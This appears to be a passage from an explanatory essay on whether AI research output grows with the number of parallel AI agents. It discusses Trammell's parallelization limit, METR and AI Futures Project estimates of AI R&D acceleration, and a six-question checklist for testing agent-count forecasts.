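Trammell objects that both λ and r leave out a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Without that limit, any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In his model, output depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If only 400 copies can work usefully with today's tools, 10,000 copies produce 20 times one copy's output at λ = 0.5, rather than 100 times.

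Better tools raise that limit, so the outcome depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

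Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Like Patel, he expects copies of a model to be much easier to coordinate than people. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says that today's copies are much less varied than human teams, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

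### Fast progress without a square law

AI progress can be fast even if output does not grow with the square of the number of agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed staff and examined internal data. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

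Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

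*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), calculates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) By Forethought's exponents, a company could get this speed-up from 5.9 times as much parallel labour, or from researchers who work 2.9 times as fast. Either is plausible at a company whose staff use AI agents all day.

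If the pace of research grew with the square of the workforce, 30% more workers would produce the same speed-up. If a company rapidly multiplied its agents but only doubled its pace, that would be strong evidence against this relationship. METR's public figures can't be used for this test because they don't include a count of agents.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. He estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after allowing for this growth in computing. METR was confident that faster growth in training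 computing did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out an effect from the computing used for experiments.

Lifland and colleagues had not expected so much acceleration so soon. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. When they keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median arrival date for AI that can replace the best researchers is February 2027. The forecast is later if they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the acceleration must then have grown more gradually.

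Their model penalises parallel labour heavily and still turned out to be too slow. This could mean that λ is higher for AI than they assumed, or that coding agents or research taste improved faster. Their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion. Several of their other methods don't need a value for λ because they extrapolate observed trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic.

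The limits on parallel work may also not have taken effect yet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) states that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Such compounding comes from better AI producing better AI, which can happen even if adding copies brings steeply diminishing returns.

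Forecasts of slower progress can also imply enormous change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published nine months before the Anthropic assessment, uses deliberately conservative assumptions, but most of its simulations still project 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

### Checking a forecast based on agent numbers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that look for better ways to train AI models. It plans to run 10,000 and forecasts a hundredfold gain, because the number of pairs will grow about a hundredfold. Six questions are enough to test the forecast:

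1. What does the number count? If the company starts 10,000 agents over a 30-day month and each runs for an hour, only about 14 are running at any moment. Qian and Liu's count for China was really an estimate of people using AI at work.

2. What share of the possible connections do the agents use? If each agent reports to one planner in a tree, 10,000 agents have 9,999 links out of almost 50 million possible ones, or 0.02%.

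3. What does a used link add? The company can find out with an equal-budget comparison between the connected team and the same agents working without messages.

4. What does a link cost? If every agent reads a 200-token report from every other agent, one round takes about 20 billion tokens. Sending the same reports up the tree takes about 2 million.

5. How independent are the agents? If they vote on which idea to pursue and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the effective team size is only about 10. If they run experiments, the company should count how many of those experiments are really different.

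6. Does the task divide? If the project needs 50 day-long rounds of training, each depending on the last, it will take at least 50 days. There also have to be enough chips to run the experiments that can happen in parallel.

Even if all the agents run separate experiments at the same time and have enough computing power, values of λ from 0.5 to 0.75 imply that ten times as many agents will produce only 3.2 to 5.6 times as much output. The company could narrow that range by giving 250 agents and 1,000 agents the same problem for a week. If the larger group makes 2.3 times as much progress, λ is about 0.6, and 10,000 agents should make about four times as much progress as 1,000. That projection would be too high if the 10,000 agents ran out of separate experiments to try.
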